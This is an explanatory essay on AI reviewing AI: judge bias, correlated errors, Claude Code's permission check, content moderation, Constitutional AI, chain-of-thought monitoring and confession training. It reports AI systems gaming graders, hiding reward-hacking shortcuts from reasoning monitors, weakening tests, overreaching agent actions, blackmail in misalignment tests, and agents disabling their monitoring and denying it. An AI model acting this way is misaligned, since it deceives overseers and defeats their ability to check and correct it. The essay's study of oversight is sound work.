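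Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of similar models, when comparing outputs. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether this happens because models recognise their own text. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then saw pairs of unlabelled summaries and had to pick the better one in one test and the one it had written in another. GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases when the summaries swapped places, so the researchers asked every question in both orders and averaged the results.

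GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 picked out theirs more than 90% of the time. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove recognition causes the preference.

Models may also favor their own output because its wording is familiar. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a given model. A model's own output usually has low perplexity because the model chose words it rated as probable. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most models gave low-perplexity text higher marks than people did.

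If judges favour their own work because they recognise it, paraphrasing the work should help. If they favour it because the text is familiar, a second model that learned from similar text may favour it too. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found signs of both causes. It compared how judges treated their own and other models' outputs of similar perplexity, using a ratio that is above 1 when a judge favours itself. For the most familiar (lowest-perplexity) outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on coding problems but only 1.03 on health questions. Judges also favoured their own outputs more when they recognised them.

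In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude and GPT judges also gave higher scores to other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that nine judges gave higher marks to models that tended to make the same mistakes as they did, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model got more right on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

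A judge model that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer correct whenever another model gives it, even if the judge has no bias toward a familiar style.

### Favouritism or a hard question?

A model that prefers its own work may be right. If a strong model writes the better answer in 90% of comparisons with a weak one, a perfect judge would choose the strong model's answer 90% of the time. Researchers therefore look at cases where the judge's own answer was worse. In maths and coding, they can check which answer was right. For open-ended writing, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used three outside models as judges, which may have blind spots of their own.

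A judge choosing its own worse answer doesn't prove favouritism, because a judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell the answers apart. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions on which the judge's own answer had lost, replaced that answer with another model's losing answer to the same question, and ran the judge again. A judge that simply can't tell the answers apart should choose the other model's bad answer about as often as its own.

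| Judge and task | Average chance of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, knowledge questions | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge questions | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Each row uses fewer than 150 questions, but the full study made 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control, and this remainder was often larger in larger models. In the last row, which repeats Panickssery and colleagues' summary task, GPT-4 was less likely to choose the worse summary when it had written it than when another model had. That fits poorly with the recognition theory, but the result depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were worse.

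For a team choosing a reviewer, favouritism therefore seems to be a smaller problem than failure to detect errors. A judge that cannot detect a bad answer will approve it whoever wrote it, and a second model helps only if it can detect some of the errors that the author could not.

### How often two models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random mistakes would match a third of the time, since there were three wrong options. Some matches may come from errors in the answer key, where both models were right.

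More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies. Coming from the same company raised the rate of matching mistakes by about 2 percentage points, while a typical increase in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

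Accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so a measure of shared error has to allow for chance. The standard correction is

**(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Here "agreement" means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of questions by chance, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so the score is 0.5. When the two models have equal error rates, this score equals r in the formula for shared misses. Goel and colleagues refined the score by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability a model gives to each option. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with similarly accurate models from other developers. The scores rose with accuracy,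 and harder questions explained little of the rise.

Both studies used models far behind today's, so they show the trend only up to about 2024. They also used exam questions, and the correlation varies a great deal with the task. The table draws on *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) for the task of estimating quantities, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) for forecasting events after the models' training, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

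| Task | Closely related models | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating quantities | 0.91 (one model asked twice) | 0.59 |
| Forecasting | 0.75 (Claude models) | 0.53 (Claude and Qwen) |
| Relating two sentences | 0.44 (same company) | 0.39 (different companies) |

Asking a different model helps in every row, though the benefit ranges from large to almost nothing. The correlation between two models' errors can also vary by task. Of the 36 pairs Kohli tested, a Claude and a Gemini model had the most strongly correlated errors, at 0.60. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini had almost uncorrelated errors on 62 other tasks, at 0.12.

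Adding more models does not solve the problem. Kohli had nine judges from seven companies vote, and calculated how many independent votes theirs were equivalent to with a formula from survey sampling, k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. The test counted whatever most of 100 people had chosen as the right answer, and many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of these errors were defensible readings. But the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, on a test with clearer answers.

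Shared errors can also come from the instructions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built for judging, possibly because the human markers followed unwritten conventions. If so, adding those conventions to the instructions would help every reviewer.

Gorbett and colleagues find some shared errors without an answer key by asking both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the method found between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

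### What the second model adds

Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of the 50 errors in the running example. With Kohli's average correlation of 0.39, the chance that both miss an error is 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.16, or about 10%, so about five errors remain. In the table, one assumption changes at a time.

| Second reviewer | r | Errors that survive both |
|---|---|---|
| Same company, catches 80% | 0.44 | 5.5 |
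| Different company, catches 80% | 0.39 | 5.1 |
| Different company, catches 90% | 0.39 | 3.3 |
| Independent, catches 80% | 0 | 2.0 |

On these figures, which company made the reviewer hardly matters, and how good the reviewer is matters much more. Gorbett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using verdicts read from models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but changed the rate of shared errors by less than one percentage point.

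Better models would leave fewer errors in total, but the two reviewers would share a larger proportion of their misses. If both reviewers missed 20% of errors and r was 0.39, about five of the 50 errors would survive, and the second reviewer would overlook 51% of what the first one missed. If both missed only 5% and r rose to 0.6, about 1.6 errors would survive, but the second reviewer would overlook 62% of what the first one missed.

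Whether two models come from the same family seems to matter more when one reviews the other's full solution than when both judge the same short claim. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had open models solve problems and check one another's solutions. They measured how much accuracy would improve if the solver discarded every solution the reviewer rejected and tried again. Suppose the solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and the reviewer accepts 54 of the right solutions and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 82% of the 66 accepted solutions are right, a gain of 22 points. If the reviewer makes more of the same mistakes as the solver and accepts 24 wrong solutions, the gain falls to 9 points.

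Gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from other model families. The more closely a reviewer's own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Training models to reason at length reduced their gains from checking themselves and increased the gains they gave models from other families. Part of the cross-family advantage probably arises because a strong model reviewing other families is checking weaker models, which leave more errors to find.

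When a second model improves results, it is hard to tell whether its accuracy or its independence is responsible. In *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026), five attempts to get a useful extra vote from the same model produced no reliable gain. A different model raised accuracy on coding problems by 17.5 points in the cases where its vote could change the result. But that model was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the original, so its higher accuracy may explain most of the gain.

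### Judging actions without the explanations

Withholding some information from a reviewer can also make it more independent. In Claude Code's automated permission check, one Claude model reviews the actions of another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains the design.

The agent does not need approval to read files or to make edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo. The second model reviews riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the exact commands the agent proposes. The software removes the agent's explanations, so a claim such as "the user implicitly approved it" cannot influence the review. It also removes the results of earlier commands, because a web page or file could contain instructions planted by an attacker.

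Anthropic tried giving the check other combinations of information. When it also received the agent's messages and the results of its commands, it caught fewer overreaching actions. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Without the results, though, the check cannot determine whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" looked up that name or invented it.

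When an agent delegates part of its task to a second agent, the first agent's instructions replace the user's, so anything in them looks authorised even if the user never asked for it. The check therefore also runs at the handover, while the user's original request is still visible, and again when the second agent reports back.

The check has two stages. A quick screen answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model looks at the same information again and reasons before it decides.

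| | False alarms among 10,000 real actions | Misses among 52 real overreaching actions | Misses among 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screen alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the screen has flagged, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The screen alone would block about nine of them, along with 849 harmless ones. The two stages together would block about eight, along with 40 harmless ones. Adding the second stage would therefore spare the agent more than 800 interruptions but let through about one more dangerous action. That tradeoff may be acceptable if the missed action deletes a test file, but not if it deletes a company's only backup.

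The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The test therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the check may be worse at catching.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The check has to interpret how much a vague request allows, and a model from another company might interpret it the same way.

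False alarms do less harm here than in many reviews because the agent learns why the check blocked the action and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user.

Besides the 89% catch rate from the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's August 2026 post reported how the check performed against synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Anthropic had responded to the attacks mainly by giving the check more facts, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved check caught about half of those it used to miss and missed about 2% of those it used to catch. Over all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The post gives no new false alarm rate, so it does not show whether the improved check also causes more interruptions. Its miss rates also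 come from different sets of actions than the 17%, so they do not show that the check now misses less real overreach.

Another test in the same post shows how a reviewer can get credit for the strength of the model it checks. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tried to hijack agents with planted instructions. None of its attacks succeeded against three Claude models running with the check, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, which left the check almost nothing to catch. OpenAI's comparable mode had more to catch, and the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 19% to 5.8% with it on.

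### Tests and measurements

All the reviewers described so far give opinions. A software test instead produces a result that a persuasive explanation cannot change. The computer running the test doesn't share a language model's blind spots, but whoever wrote the test may share some of them.

Suppose a shop asks for a 10% discount on orders over $100. A model reads this as "$100 or more", writes the code that way, and then writes a test that expects a discount on an order of exactly $100. The test passes because it rests on the same misreading as the code, much as two reviewers with r = 1 agree. A model that writes its tests from the finished code can do worse, because it may record an existing bug as the expected result. An agent told to make all the tests pass can do so by weakening a test.

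It helps to have someone else, either a person or a second model in a fresh conversation, work out the expected results from the original request without seeing the code. The shop's owner can say what an order of exactly $100 should cost without reading any code. Programmers can also check the tests by planting small faults in the program and counting how many make a test fail. If the tests catch only 60 of 100 planted faults, passing them all is weak evidence that the code is sound. This method only measures whether the tests notice changes in the code, so it cannot show that the code does what the shop wanted.

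Some tests check a general rule instead of a single expected result. For a program that compresses files, the rule might be that compressing a file and then restoring it gives back the original. A computer can try this on thousands of random files, including many the author would never have thought of.

Measurements settle other disputes. If a model reports that its change makes a page load twice as fast, a timer can confirm it. The result applies only to the machine, data and number of visitors in the trial, and it doesn't show whether the page still displays the right prices.

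Lu and colleagues found that AI reviewers also helped most on problems whose answers have a checkable structure, such as sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics, and helped less on factual questions.

### Proof checkers and what the theorem says

A proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones someone tested. In a proof checker such as Lean, an author writes a precise statement and a proof, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the rules. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a language model found it, or how unreliable the model usually is.

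The statement may still not mean what people intended. For example, a bank might want proof that no account balance ever falls below zero. If the author represents balances as natural numbers, which start at zero, the theorem is automatically true. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so taking $50 from an account holding $30 leaves $0. The proof is valid even though the customer has withdrawn $20 more than the account held.

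A statement can also leave out a requirement. If it requires a program to return a list in order but not to keep all the items, the program can satisfy it by returning an empty list. The assumptions may also contradict one another, in which case anything follows from them and the theorem applies to nothing. Lean lets an author add new assumptions or mark a step as unproved, which produces a warning, so a reviewer should have Lean list everything the proof depends on.

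Proof checkers thus let the reviewer check the statement and its definitions instead of the proof. These are usually much shorter, so the reviewer has far less to read when the proof runs to hundreds of pages. But reading them still takes judgement. A second model can help by looking for cases that satisfy the formal statement but break the intended rule, as the $50 withdrawal does. Anyone can then check those cases by hand.

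Most software has no complete formal specification to prove it against. Nobody has written down exactly what a good search page does, for example, and a team that changes its requirements every week would have to revise the specification just as often. People and models still have to judge what tests and proofs don't cover.

### How good AI code reviewers are

AI review has become common. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites GitHub's report that its Copilot reviewer has completed more than 60 million reviews and that more than one in five reviews on the site now involves an agent. It also cites the analytics company Faros AI, which followed 22,000 developers and found that merges without any review rose by 31.3% as teams adopted more AI. An AI reviewer may be the only reviewer those changes would get.

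The best agents in Pereira and colleagues' test caught about a third of known bugs, while the best in Yang and colleagues' caught 71.9%. Both tests measured whether an agent found bugs that people had already confirmed, so neither shows how many bugs both people and agents miss.

Much less is known about false alarms. Measuring the false alarm rate requires a set of changes known to be sound, and few programs come with one. Researchers usually measure the share of comments that are useful instead, but a tool can score well on that while missing most bugs, as Gemini Code Assist did. A comment that matches no bug on the researchers' list may still be correct, because the list is incomplete.

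The share of comments that authors act on, which was 52.7% at OpenAI, has similar problems. Authors sometimes ignore a correct warning, and sometimes make a needless change because that is quicker than arguing. The true share of correct comments could therefore be higher or lower. The figure also comes from programmers using their own company's tool.

AI may tend to make particular kinds of mistakes when it writes code. Osmani describes a CodeRabbit study of 470 open-source pull requests, in which those written with AI had about 1.7 times as many problems as those written by people alone. Logic errors were about 75% more common, and security problems 1.5 to 2 times as common. CodeRabbit sells AI review, and the changes in the two groups may have differed in size or difficulty. Still, a team comparing AI reviewers could plant such errors in some of its own changes, leave other, carefully checked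 changes alone, and count the catches and false alarms.

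## Models that moderate themselves

In self-moderation, a model decides whether its own output or action is allowed under a policy that somebody wrote. This differs from code review, which checks whether a program works.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to break into a neighbour's wifi. The model may refuse because of its training, a separate program may block the exchange, or a person may read it later and suspend the account.

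### Who decides and who writes the policy

| Where the decision happens | How it works | Who writes the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | Training has taught the model to refuse or to limit its answer | The model's developer |
| In a separate filter | Another program labels the request or the answer and blocks what breaks the rules | The filter's developer or the company using it |
| With a human moderator | A person reads the exchange, often after a complaint or an automated flag | The company running the service |

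When a model itself decides to refuse, it leaves no separate record of the decision, and changing the policy usually takes more training. Developers used to teach models either to help fully or to refuse outright. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5* describes a move to "safe-completions", in which the model gives as much help as the policy allows. The model might explain how to secure a wifi network without explaining how to break into one.

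Some filters come with a fixed policy. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* describes a free tool that looks for sexual, hateful or violent text and text that promotes self-harm, all of which OpenAI's policy prohibits. A company that relies on this tool adopts OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes two models that label text under whatever policy they are given. A forum for collectors of antique weapons could give them a policy that allows talk of swords but bans offers to sell them.

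### Constitutional AI

In 2022, developers typically taught models to avoid harm by having people compare tens of thousands of replies. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced those judgements of harm with 16 written principles, called a constitution. The method has six steps.

1. Researchers give a model trained only to be helpful a request designed to draw out a harmful reply. Asked about the neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app for breaking in.
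2. They ask the model to criticise its reply under one of the principles. It writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. They ask it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and it now advises against breaking in. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has written four revisions, each time under a randomly chosen principle.
4. The researchers remove the criticism and train a new model on the requests and revised replies, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.
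5. The new model writes two replies to each harmful request, and a "feedback model" estimates which one better fits a principle.
6. These comparisons, mixed with people's comparisons of helpfulness, train a scoring model. The new model then practises writing replies that earn high scores.

The feedback model had usually been trained on large amounts of text but not as an assistant. The comparisons in step 5 therefore came from a closely related model rather than the model being trained. There were 182,831 comparisons, one for each harmful request in the first stage. People wrote 42,496 of those requests, and a model generated the rest.

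Paid testers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human judgements of harm, and about as helpful. The new models also hardly ever avoided sensitive questions. But the comparison probably favoured them. Bai and colleagues told the testers to prefer replies that explained an objection over replies that avoided the subject, while the older models had learned from ratings that probably rewarded avoidance.

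The criticism in step 2 was often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts. With large models, asking for a revision straight away worked almost as well as asking for criticism first. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from telling the model to remove harmful content rather than from the model finding a particular fault. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect, in which self-review seemed to improve writing because the review prompt explained the task better.

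Too much training in step 6 made some models overly harsh and led others to add the same comforting phrases to most replies, telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The scoring model rewarded reassurance, so the models gave it whether or not it fitted the question.

Bai and colleagues found that rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction helped. They also limited how much a single comparison could influence training. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, it nearly always gave its choice a probability close to 100%, and results improved when the researchers capped the recorded probability at 60%.

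### How far the training carries over

The researchers chose the 16 principles in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way, and thought a larger group should eventually rewrite them. Anthropic's current policy, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is much longer. It describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its models, and lists several Claude models as authors. Models can now help write the policy they will later apply to themselves, although the lead authors are people.

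A policy can't cover every situation, so it matters whether a model behaves well in situations it wasn't trained on. Anthropic studied this in 2026 using tests of "agentic misalignment", in which an agent in a fictional story has a reason to do something harmful, such as blackmailing an employee who plans to replace it.

Training a model on good behaviour in situations like those in the test improved its test results, but not its results in separate automated audits that used other situations. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

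Other kinds of training carried over better, even though they looked nothing like the tests. One was a set of conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Another combined documents about the constitution with stories about AI systems behaving admirably, which reduced agentic misalignment to less than a third of its earlier rate. Anthropic found that explaining why some actions are better than others was more effective than only showing the model good behaviour.

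Documents about a policy can also change what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read artificial documents discussing a written policy before training them on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which policy the documents had discussed. This can happen because a few examples are compatible with many rules. An example in which a model politely declines to share a stranger's address fits both a rule about protecting privacy and a rule about avoiding legal trouble, and the documents can affect which rule the model learns.

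These results support training on reasons as well as examples. They do not show that a model will follow its policy in every situation, because the audits also cover a limited set.

### Moderating what people post

Language models also moderate people's posts. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) proposed having GPT-4 apply a platform's written policy to what its users post. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* explains the method. A person and GPT-4 label the same posts, and GPT-4 explains its label where they disagree. The person then clarifies the policy until the labels match. Finally, a smaller model learns from GPT-4's labels and does the daily moderation at lower cost.

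OpenAI's main argument was speed. Training human moderators to apply a new policy can take months, but GPT-4 could apply it within hours. But a badly worded rule would also take effect on every post at once, before anybody had seen how it worked in practice.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is now making this change on a very large scale. According to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026), it planned to send more of its human review requests to language models by the end of the year. Meta employees told *The Guardian* in November that the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that break no rules (Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). Some of the remaining human teams have half their former staff.

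Meta replied that its latest AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its content rules, and find 10% more real violations. Meta and its employees could both be right, because mistakes can fall overall while rising for some users. Suppose human moderators make 1,000 mistakes, 800 in English and 200 in other languages. If an AI system makes 570 in English and 300 in other languages, the total falls by 13%, but mistakes in other languages rise by 50%. Meta gave no figures by language, so it did not answer its employees' complaint.

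Dialects raise the same problem within a language. A word that is an insult in one community may be a friendly greeting in another, and a test that pools all English posts would not show which speakers lose posts unfairly. A random audit would include few posts in a rare dialect, so an auditor would need to sample that dialect separately and have its speakers judge the posts.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people who lose an account by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. Suppose 1,000 users appeal against wrongful bans. A human reviewer who recognises 80% of the mistakes would restore 800 accounts, but a model similar to the one that issued the bans would restore only 300 if it repeated 70% of the mistakes. The company might then conclude from the 70% failure rate that most of the bans were correct.

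In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, repeats its argument that automated moderation should be transparent and easy to appeal. It concedes in the title of a second part, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace*, that platforms will not give up automated moderation. Other campaigners worry more about what moderators miss. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, CyberWell complains of inconsistent enforcement against accounts that have large audiences and repeatedly spread hateful content.

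A stricter filter would remove more hateful posts but also more innocent ones. A more accurate model can reduce both kinds of mistake, but somebody still has to choose how many wrongful removals to accept for each hateful post removed. The policy should state that choice, and a model cannot make it by applying the policy more carefully.

### When the check becomes a training target

A reasoning model's written working can show reviewers what the model is doing. If a coding model writes that it will change the tests to make them pass, a reviewer can catch it. Penalising such statements in training can teach the model to leave them out.

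A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and the model finds an honest solution 40% of the time, while a shortcut always fools the grader. Suppose also that the model loses half a point if it mentions the shortcut.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Attempts an honest solution | 0.4 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 |

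Training strengthens whatever behavior earns the most reward, which here is the silent shortcut. A larger penalty would make open shortcuts earn less than honest work, but silent shortcuts would still earn the most.

Google found this pattern in one of its own training runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

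If the 26% is a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, these are the rough figures for every 100 shortcuts at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A reviewer who relied on the written reasoning would have missed about four times as many shortcuts by the end, even though a simple count of suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

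This was a small run, and its model never became part of a product. Google also did a similar run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, and that model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the first model's silence about them. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

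Other developers have made the same mistake. The AI safety non-profit Redwood Research criticises Anthropic for it in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought, the written reasoning). Redwood warns that a developer can cause similar harm without any direct penalty. A developer that keeps discarding versions of a model it catches misbehaving may end up with one whose misbehaviour is harder to notice.

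### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that rewarded a version of GPT-5 Thinking for honest disclosure. After answering, the model is asked for a "confession", a separate report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A second model scores the report only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

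In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after an opening sentence of 11 words, apparently to satisfy a grader that would not count the words. In its confession, it reported that it had not followed the instruction.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the method to an anonymous tip line that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they stole. In Google's run, by contrast, an admission reduced the model's reward, so the two results are compatible. Both suggest that what a model discloses depends heavily on how much disclosure reduces its reward in training.

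OpenAI tested the model in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour it failed to confess was higher.

| Share of cases with misbehaviour | Share of misbehaviour not confessed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
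| 20% | 22% |
| 10% | 44% |

The same figure could thus describe a good detector or a mediocre one, depending on how often the tests provoked misbehaviour.

Another experiment gives more reason for optimism. OpenAI deliberately trained a model with a grader that was easy to fool, and used that grader to score both the model's answers and its confessions. As the model learned to exploit the grader, its answers got worse but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures. OpenAI thinks this happened because telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent false account.

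That may change as models improve. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* argues that a grader can verify a confession of "this is fine" only by checking the original work, so the confession doesn't help when the work is too hard to check. The commenter still expects the method to help with blatant cheating, where evidence is easier to find.

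Confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it, as OpenAI acknowledges. A developer who penalised the model for what it confessed, which would be the simplest way to try to fix the behaviour, would restore its incentive to stay silent. The developer could instead use the confessions to find and correct faulty graders, such as one that accepts a false word count.

### Can a flawed model judge itself?

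The main objection to self-moderation is that a flaw in a model's behaviour may also affect its judgement. How serious this is depends on the flaw.

In the wifi example, the model helped with the break-in because its training had rewarded only helpfulness, but it recognised the harm when asked. Constitutional AI works well on such flaws because the model already has the knowledge to correct them.

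Self-criticism fails when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Suppose a model recommends mixing two cleaning products and has not learned that they produce a poisonous gas. It will not mention the gas in its criticism, it will keep the advice in its revision, and the next model will learn the advice as an example of a safe reply. OpenAI's confessions have the same limit. Almost all the failures to confess came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not detected, and a reward for honesty cannot make a model report a mistake it has not detected.

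Training on a model's judgements can also make a flaw more consistent. If a feedback model picks the wrong reply at random in 10% of comparisons, the other 90% outweigh the mistakes. If it always picks the wrong reply when the user writes in a certain dialect, no comparisons correct the mistake, and the new model learns it as a rule.

The policy itself may be wrong. If it omits protection for people's medical records, a model or human moderator following it perfectly will leak them. An outside auditor might notice the gap, but only if they can question the policy as well as check whether the model follows it.

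The usual reply to the objection is that self-moderation is one layer among several. OpenAI presents confessions as one such layer, alongside the monitoring of written reasoning and other safeguards. If a trained refusal, a filter and a human moderator each miss 20% of harmful requests, and their misses are independent, only 80 of 10,000 such requests get past all three.

But suppose 1,000 of those requests use slang that none of the three layers recognizes. If each layer still misses 20% overall, the three together let through all 1,000 of these and about 12 of the other 9,000. In total, about 1,012 harmful requests succeed, more than twelve times as many as before. A fourth layer that does not recognize the slang would stop almost none of them.

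Some layers are also less independent than they appear. In OpenAI's 2023 proposal, the small model that does the daily moderation learns from GPT-4's labels, so it will tend to repeat GPT-4's mistakes. A reviewing model from another company may share fewer of those mistakes. Even the same model tends to judge its own actions less leniently in a fresh conversation.

A layer also has to be one that the model can't weaken. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

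Extra layers also add false alarms. If each of the three layers independently blocks 2% of harmless requests, together they block about 6%, including some from people asking how to secure their own wifi.

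## Responsibility, independence and skill

Some objections to automated review would remain even if it caught as many errors as people do. They concern who answers for the errors it misses, whether a company can credibly check itself, whether people keep the skill to check work themselves, and what happens when a tool that reviews work is also used to evaluate the people who did it.

### Who answers for a missed error

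In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

The law treats AI tools as property, so they cannot bear responsibility. *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, by Tate and Yang, explains that responsibility usually falls on the organisation using the tool, and sometimes on the tool's maker or whoever supplied faulty data. Within the organisation, though, one reviewer may be blamed. Tate and Yang describe staff who use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, often on a subject they don't know, and send it for approval to an expert, who needs hours to correct it. They estimate, from a discussion with people in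 industry, that reviewers used to do about 20% of the work on such a document and now do more than 80%. Some reviewers let reports through because they can't keep up, and may still be blamed for approving them.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named the problem of the nearest human operator taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

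One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about a recurring blockage. A programmer is in a similar position when approving a one-line command whose effects they can't see.

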